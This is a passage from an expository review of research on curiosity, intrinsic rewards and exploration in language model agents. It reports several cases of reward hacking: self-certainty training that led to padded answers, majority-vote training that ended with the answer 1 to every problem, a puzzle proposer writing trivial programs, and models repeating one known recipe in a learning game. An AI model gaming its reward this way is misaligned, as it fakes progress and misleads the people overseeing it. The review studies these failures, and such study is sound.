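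Lehman and Stanley saw a version of this when they opened the maze's outer wall. Robots could end up in endless new places outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit. A designer can cap a number that might grow without limit, but only after noticing it. Language model agents' projects can also contain counts that grow this way, such as the number of pages on a website, though nothing in those projects computes a novelty score.

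### Rewarding a language model for confidence

Novelty rewards have caused trouble with language models too. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a model for writing novel test prompts and had to add a penalty for gibberish. Since 2025, many researchers have trained models on their own confidence or agreement, mostly to improve reasoning without having to collect correct answers. Amayuelas and colleagues don't count signals computed from a model's own output as curiosity, because these signals don't involve predicting how an environment will respond. The signals are still intrinsic rewards, and the model has unusually direct control over them because it writes the text being scored.

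*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from all being equal. At each position, self-certainty is −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ), where V is the vocabulary size and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The reward is the average over the response. The score has no upper limit. With a two-token vocabulary and base-2 logarithms, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.74, and 99% and 1% score 2.33.

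The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem. Training makes solutions with above-average self-certainty more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after training on 7,500 problems.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on agreement | Trained on self-certainty |
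|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better on code, although the model had trained only on mathematics. The Qwen models may have been trained on the test questions in pretraining, which could account for such gains. But Intuitor also raised the MATH score of OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, from 30.2% to 37.2%, about as much as rewarding correct answers did.

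A small change to the reward can ruin the training, and the damage tends to match the formula.

| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Low entropy (probability concentrated on few tokens) | Repeat one character, whatever the prompt |
| Total log-probability of the response | Write shorter and shorter responses |
| Average log-probability per token | Write overlong responses |
| Self-certainty, judged by a frozen copy of the original model | Add an already solved problem to its answer |

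The two log-probability rewards fail for arithmetical reasons. If each token has a probability of 1/2, a ten-token response has a total log-probability of −10 bits and a two-token response has −2, so rewarding the total favors short responses. Rewarding the average removes that incentive, because both responses average −1 bit per token. But adding ten almost certain tokens, such as a repeated phrase, to the ten-token response raises its average to about −0.5, so the learner can increase its reward by padding.

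With the frozen judge, responses suddenly grew longer and accuracy collapsed at around the hundredth update. This didn't happen when the model being trained also acted as the judge, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues conclude that a judge that changes along with the model prevents reward hacking. Their results with larger models are a reason for caution about this conclusion. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and Intuitor's original settings made this worse. They needed a simpler system prompt, smaller updates and more responses per problem to stabilise training.

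The main runs were also short, at no more than 117 updates. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested a range of intrinsic rewards for longer and reports that every method eventually collapsed, regardless of tuning. It attributes both the early gains and the later collapse to the rewards amplifying whatever the model already prefers, which helps only while its preferred answers are mostly right.

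### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement as the reward instead. The model answers each mathematics problem 32 times, and a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer, so the reward contains some information about correctness.

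At first this worked well. Peak accuracy on new competition problems was roughly double the starting level with each of three training sets, and with two of them it matched the accuracy from training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the reward suddenly rose. By update 1,200, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by random text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

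The optimisation had worked correctly, because giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward and requires no mathematics. In a related result, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority vote for a single problem pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an odder collapse in a model trained by majority vote on science questions. The model still worked out the right result, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose for a solution, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counted only final answers, so the model could get the full reward without changing its reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three Qwen models under majority voting, and more stable results from a method that uses rephrased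 questions.

The number of training problems seems to affect whether a model collapses. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 problems, it settled on one answer for each and stayed accurate. They suspect that it soon had no more reward to gain, whereas a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing a model towards a single answer that earns reward on all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the idea that problems affect one another. Removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Correcting only the overall imbalance between answers didn't prevent collapse, because the instability moved elsewhere.

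Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse, at least for the length of their runs. They could stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect the peak. They could train on only the easiest third of the problems. Or they could have the original model vote once and keep its answers as fixed labels.

The last remedy seems to contradict Intuitor, where freezing the judge caused the hacking. Fixed labels probably avoid this problem because they reward one particular answer to each problem, and nothing else the model writes can change the score. Intuitor's frozen judge scored whatever text the model produced, so the model could search for text that the judge scored too highly. If a fixed label is wrong, the model still learns the mistake.

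*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that researchers haven't settled when training without correct answers works. It also notes that some reported gains may come from test questions in the training data or from rewards that have little to do with correctness.

### Letting a model set its own problems

A model that invents its own problems controls what it practises on as well as what it answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output for a given input, and the solver attempts them. Python runs the programs to find the correct answers, so the solver can't earn reward by merely agreeing with itself.

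The proposer's reward is meant to measure learnability. It equals 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

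The proposer's reward also depends on the solver's current success rate, not on whether the solver is improving. If a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the output will be 0 or 1, the solver will be right about half the time. The proposer will then earn about 0.5 for a puzzle from which the solver learns nothing. This is close to a noisy TV, even though the program isn't random. The researchers exclude random programs by running each program twice and comparing the outputs, although one that flips a coin would still pass half the time.

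The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, with no outside problems beyond one trivial starting example. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. When the method was tried on a smaller and a bigger model, the gains increased with model size. Extra rewards for puzzles unlike earlier ones made no significant difference.

The proposer did find one shortcut. To make the puzzles harder, the researchers asked it to build new programs, f, from earlier ones, g. It often wrote an f that returned the result of g unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). These programs met the request but were no harder than the earlier ones. The researchers dropped the idea, though they suggest that checking for such programs might have made it work.

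*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked the same method during training and found that the puzzles became harder while the model's outputs became less varied. Their variety fell more slowly when the proposer stopped learning.

Penalties can also backfire. *Search Self-play* (2025) trained a model to propose and solve questions that require searching for information. When the researchers gave the proposer a negative reward for badly formatted questions, it stopped producing valid ones. The solver's reward still rose because it was overfitting to a pool of old questions, so the reward alone was a misleading measure of progress.

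Some later designs try to block shortcuts in advance. In *G-Zero* (2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and its reward increases with how much the hint changes the other model's response. Long-winded text could produce a large change without being useful, so the method penalises length. It also penalises repetition. Each question's penalty is the share of the batch that falls in its group of similar questions. In a batch of 64, the penalty is 1/64 for a unique question and 1/4 for each of 16 similar ones.

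*CompassPlay* (2026) argues that a success rate can't show which puzzles improve the abilities the designer cares about. Its method rewards a puzzle when training on it would change the model's weights in a similar direction to training on a set of reference problems. For coding, the reference problems are outside problems with known solutions, so the reward no longer comes from the model alone.

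## Does telling a language model to be curious make it curious?

Anyone can write "be curious" in a prompt, without building a curiosity reward into the model's training. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how much difference the instruction makes. They had an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 80 command-line tasks ten times. For each task, they put a complete solution in the agent's working folder, in a file called solution.sh. The prompt didn't mention the file, so an agent that opened or ran it was following up on something unexpected.

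| Added to the basic prompt | Runs in which the agent used the file |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1% |
| Explore the environment first | 29.3% |
| Explore first, and be curious | 30.1% |
| Explore first, and investigate every file you find | 37.1% |

The curious version also warned the agent not to assume that its instructions described the best approach. Together, these additions led it to use the file in only about seven more runs out of 800. Telling it specifically to investigate every file had a much larger effect.

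The agent usually saw the solution but didn't use it. The gap between seeing and using it was widest in a test with simulated everyday apps. In 97.5% of runs, the agent read a help page listing a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it ran the command in only 0.5%. The agent might have avoided the command because it suspected a trap or considered it cheating, so Engländer and colleagues had a second model classify what agents wrote after seeing a solution. It found no agent that suspected a trap, and under 5% said they preferred their own approach. Most never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing. On the command-line tasks, the researchers also interrupted the agent when it first saw the solution file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use of the file from 37% to 53%.

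### The argument that sampling isn't curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that prompting can't make current agents curious, because the agents lack parts that curiosity requires. One co-author, Schmidhuber, was an early proposer of curiosity rewards, and the group judges language models by the standards of that tradition.

The argument assumes that a deployed model's weights are fixed, and that the usual methods for making a model "explore" change only how a program samples from the model's probabilities or what text the model reads. Temperature, for example, controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token that scores d higher than another is e^(d/T) times as likely to be picked. If d is 2, raising T from 1 to 2 cuts that ratio from 7.4 to 2.7. The agent's actions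 become more varied, but its predictions about their results don't improve. Tree search continues several lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones, while retrieval looks up documents and adds them to the context. Amayuelas and colleagues call all these methods interaction-level exploration and contrast them with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the agent gets better at predicting the environment.

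The last premise is that curiosity, as researchers in reinforcement learning have used the word, requires adaptation. Amayuelas and colleagues divide the requirement into five commitments:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predicting its own output doesn't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** The predictions improve during the run because of what the agent observes, not because of earlier training or a document it looked up.
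3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly because it expects their results to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** The improvement still affects the agent's actions after the original observations have left its context.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** In open-ended settings, the agent decides for itself what to predict.

An agent needs only the first four to be curious about an assigned subject. A prompt like "explore" or "do what you want" also requires the agent to choose the subject. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, even systems built for open-ended discovery, such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve, work on problems that people have defined.

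Their example is an agent investigating a new material. An agent that explores by chance writes a varied list of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its context. A curious agent chooses experiments for what it expects to learn. It keeps several competing hypotheses and works out what each one predicts for every experiment it could run. For example, if two hypotheses predict the same result from heating the material but only one predicts that it will dissolve in water, the agent puts it in water. It then uses the result to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

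The commitments apply to the whole system, so the part that learns doesn't have to be the language model. A system called WorldLLM uses hypotheses in plain English to predict how the environment will respond. It revises them as results come in, and rewards actions whose results they predicted badly. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting the first four commitments even though the language model's weights never change. WorldLLM doesn't choose what to investigate, because people specified what the hypotheses could be about.

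### Could learning within the context be enough?

The main objection is that a model can learn without changing its weights. A model often predicts better after reading examples in its context, an ability known as in-context learning. A simple formula can do this too. For example, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) estimates the probability that a biased coin will land heads on the next toss. It gives 1/2 before any tosses and 3/4 after eight heads in ten. Its predictions improve with more data, even though the formula never changes.

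Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this point. They grant that in-context learning can meet the commitments to predict and to update, and call it a boundary case rather than a counterexample. So the fixed weights that the argument starts from don't settle the question. But Amayuelas and colleagues deny that in-context learning is enough for retaining improvements or acting to learn.

An agent could retain what it learns by keeping written notes. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss Reflexion, which stores an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager, which stores working code for later use. They object that neither system scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can direct the agent towards what it would learn most from. This is a good objection to calling those systems curious, but it concerns acting to learn, not retention. To pass the paper's test for retention,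 an agent's predictions must stay accurate after a reset that clears its context but keeps its notes, and get worse after a reset that clears both. An agent with good notes could pass. The island agents of Cloos and colleagues would be good candidates for this test, since they kept only their notes after each hourly reset. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system built on memory could meet the commitments, but doubt that it would scale, since notes help only when they fit into a limited context.

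Acting to learn is the harder requirement. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether a frozen model could at least supply the reward for it. They trained a model to predict what happens in a family of small environments, froze it, and then used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to choose actions. One of their rewards measures how much an observation helps the frozen model predict later ones. For each later observation, the reward is log₂ p(with) − log₂ p(without), where p(with) is the probability the model gives that observation when the earlier one is in its context, and p(without) is the probability when the earlier one is hidden. If seeing the earlier observation raises the probability of a later one from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits.

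In the code-breaking game Mastermind, policies trained on this reward did about as well as policies trained to break the code. In a noisy version of the game, feedback was unreliable whenever a guess included one particular colour. A policy rewarded for surprise did worse there than random guessing, while policies rewarded for learning still did well.

Most actions on a computer or in a simulated world change what comes next, unlike a guess in Mastermind, which leaves the secret code unchanged. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that when results depend on both chance and the current state, no reward computed from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions always equals the expected information gain. Amayuelas and colleagues cite this work as showing that the approach works only when actions leave the environment unchanged. That slightly overstates the result, because a reward that differs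 from the ideal value can still be useful. More importantly, the approach required training a policy on the reward with reinforcement learning, which doesn't happen when someone types "be curious" to a deployed agent.

Amayuelas and colleagues also consider the objection that agents with tools already interact with their environments. They reply that interaction isn't enough, and cite the experiments with planted solutions as evidence that agents don't measurably improve their predictions. But those experiments measured whether agents used what they saw, and an agent could get better at predicting its environment without acting on what it learned.

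The other objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that it usually does so before deployment, while curiosity has to respond to what the agent has just observed. They are right about when the weights change, but training can give the model a habit of exploring that needs no further reward. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model to learn within each new task, complicates their reply.

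One proposed test of whether an agent acts to learn is to offer it actions of similar value for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. That preference should also disappear when researchers remove the agent's intrinsic signal. This second step is hard to run on an ordinary language model, because nobody has located a separate signal to remove.

### How thoroughly do models explore?

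An agent can explore without being curious in this strict sense. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a text-based household, science laboratory and crafting game, giving them up to 100 steps and no task. The prompt told them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible. The researchers had listed the important places, objects and possible actions in each world, and measured the share that each agent discovered.

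| Model | Average share discovered | Effect on a small model's later task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |

The last column shows how a small model, Qwen3-4B, performed on tasks after receiving a summary of the exploration. The smaller explorers often got stuck in loops or stopped early, and their summaries made Qwen3-4B perform worse. Training on task success also cut Qwen2.5-7B's coverage to 12.6%, and the trained model typically stopped after about 10 of its 100 steps. An instruction to explore can work well, but its effect depends heavily on the model and how developers trained it. High coverage also doesn't show that an agent chose its actions for what it expected to learn, since a systematic sweep would score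 well too.

Models find it easier to explore all of a small environment than to decide when to stop pursuing a promising lead. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 guesses to find the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, reached 72% of the maximum on average. A simple program reached 97% by spreading 80% of its guesses across the whole range and using the rest near the best point so far. The researchers also examined failed runs of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it soon settled on a low hill and kept guessing nearby.

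Replacing that model's history with a summary at six points in the run raised its score from 33% to 62%. This gives some support to the idea that notes can help a fixed model explore. But the researchers designed the summaries to list the gaps the model hadn't searched and to include a question about whether it was stuck, so they supplied part of the strategy. Notes that an agent writes for itself may not include such guidance.

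### Knowing the right action and taking it

Perhaps models explore poorly because they lack the knowledge to do it well. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a classic problem, the multi-armed bandit. The agent has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with its own average payout. Pressing the best button so far earns a reliable amount, but an untried button might pay more.

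A standard solution, the upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses it more, so untried buttons come first. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). Researchers call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap.

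Without instructions to follow the method, the same model tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty. It rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard solution, so it could use the information but didn't gather enough of it on its own.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Training the smallest Gemma 2 model on payouts increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a simple novelty reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share from about 50% to 70%, and the model kept some of the habit of trying new buttons. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap persists in leading ones.

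### Acting at random

A learner that can't tell which actions are informative can still explore by choosing at random. A language model's output is sampled randomly, token by token, but this doesn't guarantee that its actions will be random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers at a time, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice.

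An attacker who has watched the patrol will attack the server it inspects least, and will succeed with probability 1 − p, where p is that server's share of inspections. If the patrol inspects all four servers equally, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time, so the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. Against two other Gemini models, the attacker would succeed 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. The models could state the right strategy but did not follow it, which is another case of the knowing-doing gap.

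Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, and post-training may contribute to it. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the pretrained version of OLMo-3 7B gave each digit a probability between about 6% and 14%, but the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3. When the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, however, all but the smallest Qwen3 models could use it to choose fairly among the ten digits.

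Putting earlier choices in the context also helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose each option about equally often, although it tended to avoid its most recent picks. An agent that can see its own history may therefore vary its actions within a run, even if separate runs begin in much the same way. Calling these agents' exploration "stochastic" overstates its randomness, because the model's biases can make one action far more likely than the rest even though each token is sampled at random.

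### Four predictions

The experiments with intrinsic rewards suggest what agents might do under an open-ended goal, but most of the explanations for those results involve a reward that a deployed language model doesn't have. The table gives four predictions and ways to test them.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are drawn to noise they can't learn to predict | Offered random, learnable and constant signals, agents spend a growing share of their time on the random one | They drop the random signal as quickly as the constant one, or move on to the learnable one |
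| Agents inflate whatever they can count | Adding a visible counter to the same loose goal raises the count, but not the quality that people judge without seeing it | The counter makes no difference, or quality rises with the count |
| Agents repeat themselves once easy novelty runs out | Repetition begins after agents have tried most of what a setting offers, and stops when researchers open a new area | Repetition begins with plenty left to try, or never begins |
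| The model's prior shapes choices more than the surroundings do | Changing the model alters what agents choose more than changing the setting does | Changing the setting alters their choices more |

A deployed model isn't rewarded for being surprised, so the original reason to expect attraction to noise no longer applies. The model might still study noise for another reason, such as training that consisted of puzzles that always had an answer. But the agents that overlooked planted solutions gave too little attention to the unexpected. Attraction to noise is therefore the least likely of the four predictions to hold.

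Inflated counts are more plausible, at least where the prompt or the setting supplies a number. Novelty search favoured robots that could increase a number without limit because its formula rewarded them for it. A language model has no such formula, but an instruction to do as many kind acts as possible is an instruction to raise a number, and the model may have learned to pursue stated measures from training on measurable tasks. This explanation doesn't cover agents told to "do what you want" in a setting with nothing to count. If those agents invented counts and inflated them, the cause would have to be in the model.

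A language model may repeat an action because its context is full of earlier examples of it, whereas a curious learner loses direction when its reward fades. Schmied and colleagues filled the context with repetitions of one action and found that the smallest Gemma 2 model chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. The small models tested by Ye and colleagues got stuck in loops with most of their worlds undiscovered, which is evidence against exhausted novelty as the explanation for models of that size. For stronger models, researchers could clear the context and leave the setting unchanged. If the repetition stops, the context was probably the cause.

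The prediction about the prior depends on the absence of a reward, so it is stronger when there is none. A curious learner starts with almost no knowledge, and its reward formula and surroundings determine what it does. The same kind of reward led agents to break bricks in Breakout and to keep re-entering the maze in Bank Heist. A language model starts with strong preferences and has no reward formula to override them. Trivial details of its surroundings can still affect what it does. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, they favoured "left" and "right". A fair test would therefore have to shuffle any lists the agent sees and compare settings that allow different actions.

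## Which goals do language models pick when the choice is measured?

A short menu of goals makes choices easy to measure, and shuffling the menu between runs shows whether a player prefers a goal or just its position in the list. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August, Perszyk and Collins gave such a menu to 175 people and five language models. The players chose which potions to learn to make without being told which were worth making.

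### Six potions and a surprise test

The game lists six potions, each with one fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a set order. The player picks a potion, picks ingredients one at a time, and sees the flask fill or stay empty. With four ingredients to choose from and no repeats, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible two-ingredient recipes and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 four-ingredient ones. A blind guess succeeds about 8% of the time on an easy (two-ingredient) potion and 4% of the time on a hard (four-ingredient) one. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one potion helps with another, while others have nothing in common.

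The game begins with 12 practice attempts at assigned potions. The player then has 144 attempts at any potions they like. In a surprise test afterward, the player tries to make each potion four times, as well as two new potions whose recipes follow from the others. Human players earned no extra money or course credit for learning recipes. Without the test, a player who found one recipe and used it 144 times would have a perfect record.

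The models played the game in text, and every prompt included the rules and a full record of earlier attempts. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times, using ten versions of the game that shuffled the recipes, colours and positions. GPT-5 ran on its lowest reasoning setting. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to predict what people do.

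Three measures describe the choices. Goal entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of free attempts that went to potion i. It is 0 for a player who tries only one potion, 0.69 for an even split between two, and 1.79 for one among all six. Repetition is the share of attempts that target the same potion as the previous attempt. Goal cycles are complete rounds of all six potions in the same order.

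| Player | Success in free play | Success in test | Attempts at easy potions | Repetition | Goal entropy | Goal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 | 0 |
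| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 | 0.3 |

The test column covers the six original potions. On the two new ones, people averaged 15% and the models between 4% and 10%.

### One recipe, over and over

People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rounds. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept making it. In its median run, it succeeded on almost every free attempt but scored only 17% on the test, which is what a player who knew one of the six recipes would score. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly but failed more often.

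Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but in its median run it never made that potion successfully. In all 50 runs, the potion it tried most was the first on the list. Each run therefore consisted almost entirely of either easy or hard attempts, depending on which potion the shuffle had put first. Its overall share of easy potions was almost identical to people's only because the easy and hard runs averaged out.

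Most of the variety in Centaur's choices came from random sampling. When the researchers set the temperature to 0, so that Centaur always picked the most likely token, its repetition rose from 35% to 99%.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned nearly every recipe and moved between potions about as often as people did. But its test scores varied much less between runs than people's scores varied between individuals, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points compared with 32. People also tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen more often, 13 times on average compared with fewer than 4 for any model. This meant they didn't have to remember each failed attempt. The models had less need of such a system because they could read their whole history, but they didn't adopt it when that history was cut short.

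Molinaro and colleagues say GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were reward hacking because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label is debatable, since the prompt described a game about creating potions and never asked the player to learn all the recipes, so making the same potion 144 times broke no instruction. The result does show that these models kept using a solution that worked when nothing told them to look further.

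### Changing the prompt

The researchers then changed the prompt, asking three models either to reason step by step in up to 100 words before each choice or to act as a university student taking part for course credit. They also replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then with made-up words, so that a player combined "blickets" to make a "dax". The table shows repetition in each version. For people playing the original game, it was 54%. A dash means the researchers didn't run that combination.

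| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 98% | 69% | – |
| Student persona | 33% | 95% | 94% | – |
| Acrobatic moves | 60% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Made-up words | 49% | 99% | 87% | 94% |

Reasoning made Qwen3 32B's choices more varied, and its test score doubled to 38%. It made GPT-5's choices even less varied, while GPT-5's success in free play rose to 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through more complete rounds of the potions, perhaps because it solved them sooner and had time left to practise. The student persona led Gemini to do about ten rounds per run, while real students averaged two.

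The acrobatic version raised Claude's success in free play from 7% to 45%, so its failure in the original game wasn't simply an inability to follow the format. But Claude still repeated itself just as much. Changing the model therefore altered the choices far more than renaming everything in the game did. This partly supports the prediction that a model's prior matters more than its surroundings. The test was limited because every version had the same structure and allowed the same actions.

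Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a copy of the website people had used. It chose the same potion as before 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test. It often repeated ingredients that had already failed, whereas GPT-5 had repeated recipes that worked. GPT-5.4 had to read and operate a web page as well as play, so this doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-5 at choosing goals. But it does make the text format a less likely explanation for the difference between models and people.

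A second game tested how readily players give up a goal. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish and scores a point for each full net, but switching to another animal empties the net. The offers change over time, so switching is often the better choice. People stay with the same animal for too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B showed a similar bias, GPT-5 showed a stronger one, and Centaur switched too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. The order of the offers changed every round, so a preference for the first option can't explain why Claude switched so rarely. The human data for this game were public and may have been in Gemini's training data, which makes its resemblance to people less impressive.

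### When the instruction is to discover things

Models can explore more widely when a prompt tells them to. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them to make new elements. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Players are free to choose what to make, but the instruction to discover as many elements as possible gives them a measure of success.

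| Player | Average number of elements |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The figure for people comes from 29,493 players. Pan and colleagues then estimated how far uncertainty and empowerment explained each player's choices. They measured uncertainty as √(ln T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of turns so far and t is how often the player has used an element. After 100 turns, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used eight times scores 0.7. Empowerment in this game means how many further elements an element can lead to. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one, so a player who looks ahead should want to make a human first.

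People balanced the two considerations. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty, so they favoured elements they had rarely used, whether or not they were likely to produce anything new. Raising the temperature made the models repeat fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried also failed. Prompts that told GPT-4o to check its past attempts and try more creative combinations raised its average to 43, about the same as people's. With only five runs, the researchers couldn't distinguish this rise from chance.

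Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through a stack of layers. They searched each layer for activity that rose and fell with uncertainty, with empowerment and with the model's eventual choice. Activity in layers 1 and 2 best matched uncertainty and the choice, while activity in layer 72 best matched empowerment. They concluded that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has worked out what an element could lead to. This reading is speculative, because the model answers only after the last layer, and an early correlation doesn't prove an early decision. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unclear.

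Reasoning before answering seems to help. DeepSeek-R1, a later open reasoning model, roughly matched people, though it tried more pairs that failed. But reasoning may not explain all of o1's lead, because players have published the game's recipes online. A model that remembered more of them would discover more elements without exploring any better.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may have been trained on similar games. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains language model agents on one such game, in which they have to discover the recipes. The prompt specifies which element to make, so the training rewards finding a way to reach a given goal rather than choosing a goal.

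Reasoning made GPT-5 stick more closely to one potion in the potion game, which suggests that reasoning alone doesn't produce a wide range of goals. The instructions may matter more. Making the same element repeatedly is a failure in Little Alchemy 2, but the same behaviour looks like success in the potion game. Because the two games differ in many other ways, adding "learn as many recipes as you can" to the potion prompt would be a better test than comparing them.

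### People and trained agents in an open world

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared people with reinforcement learning agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to survive. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective and no visible score. The agents, which were not language models, learned from scratch for a million steps. Some were driven by curiosity, with a reward for either visiting varied states or gaining information, while others received an extrinsic reward for the game's achievements.

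Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five scores, which included how much of the map a player saw and how many achievements they unlocked. The agents with the extrinsic reward matched adults on one score, the average number of achievements per game. Adults already know from life that wood can become a table and that cows are food, which may account for much of their advantage.

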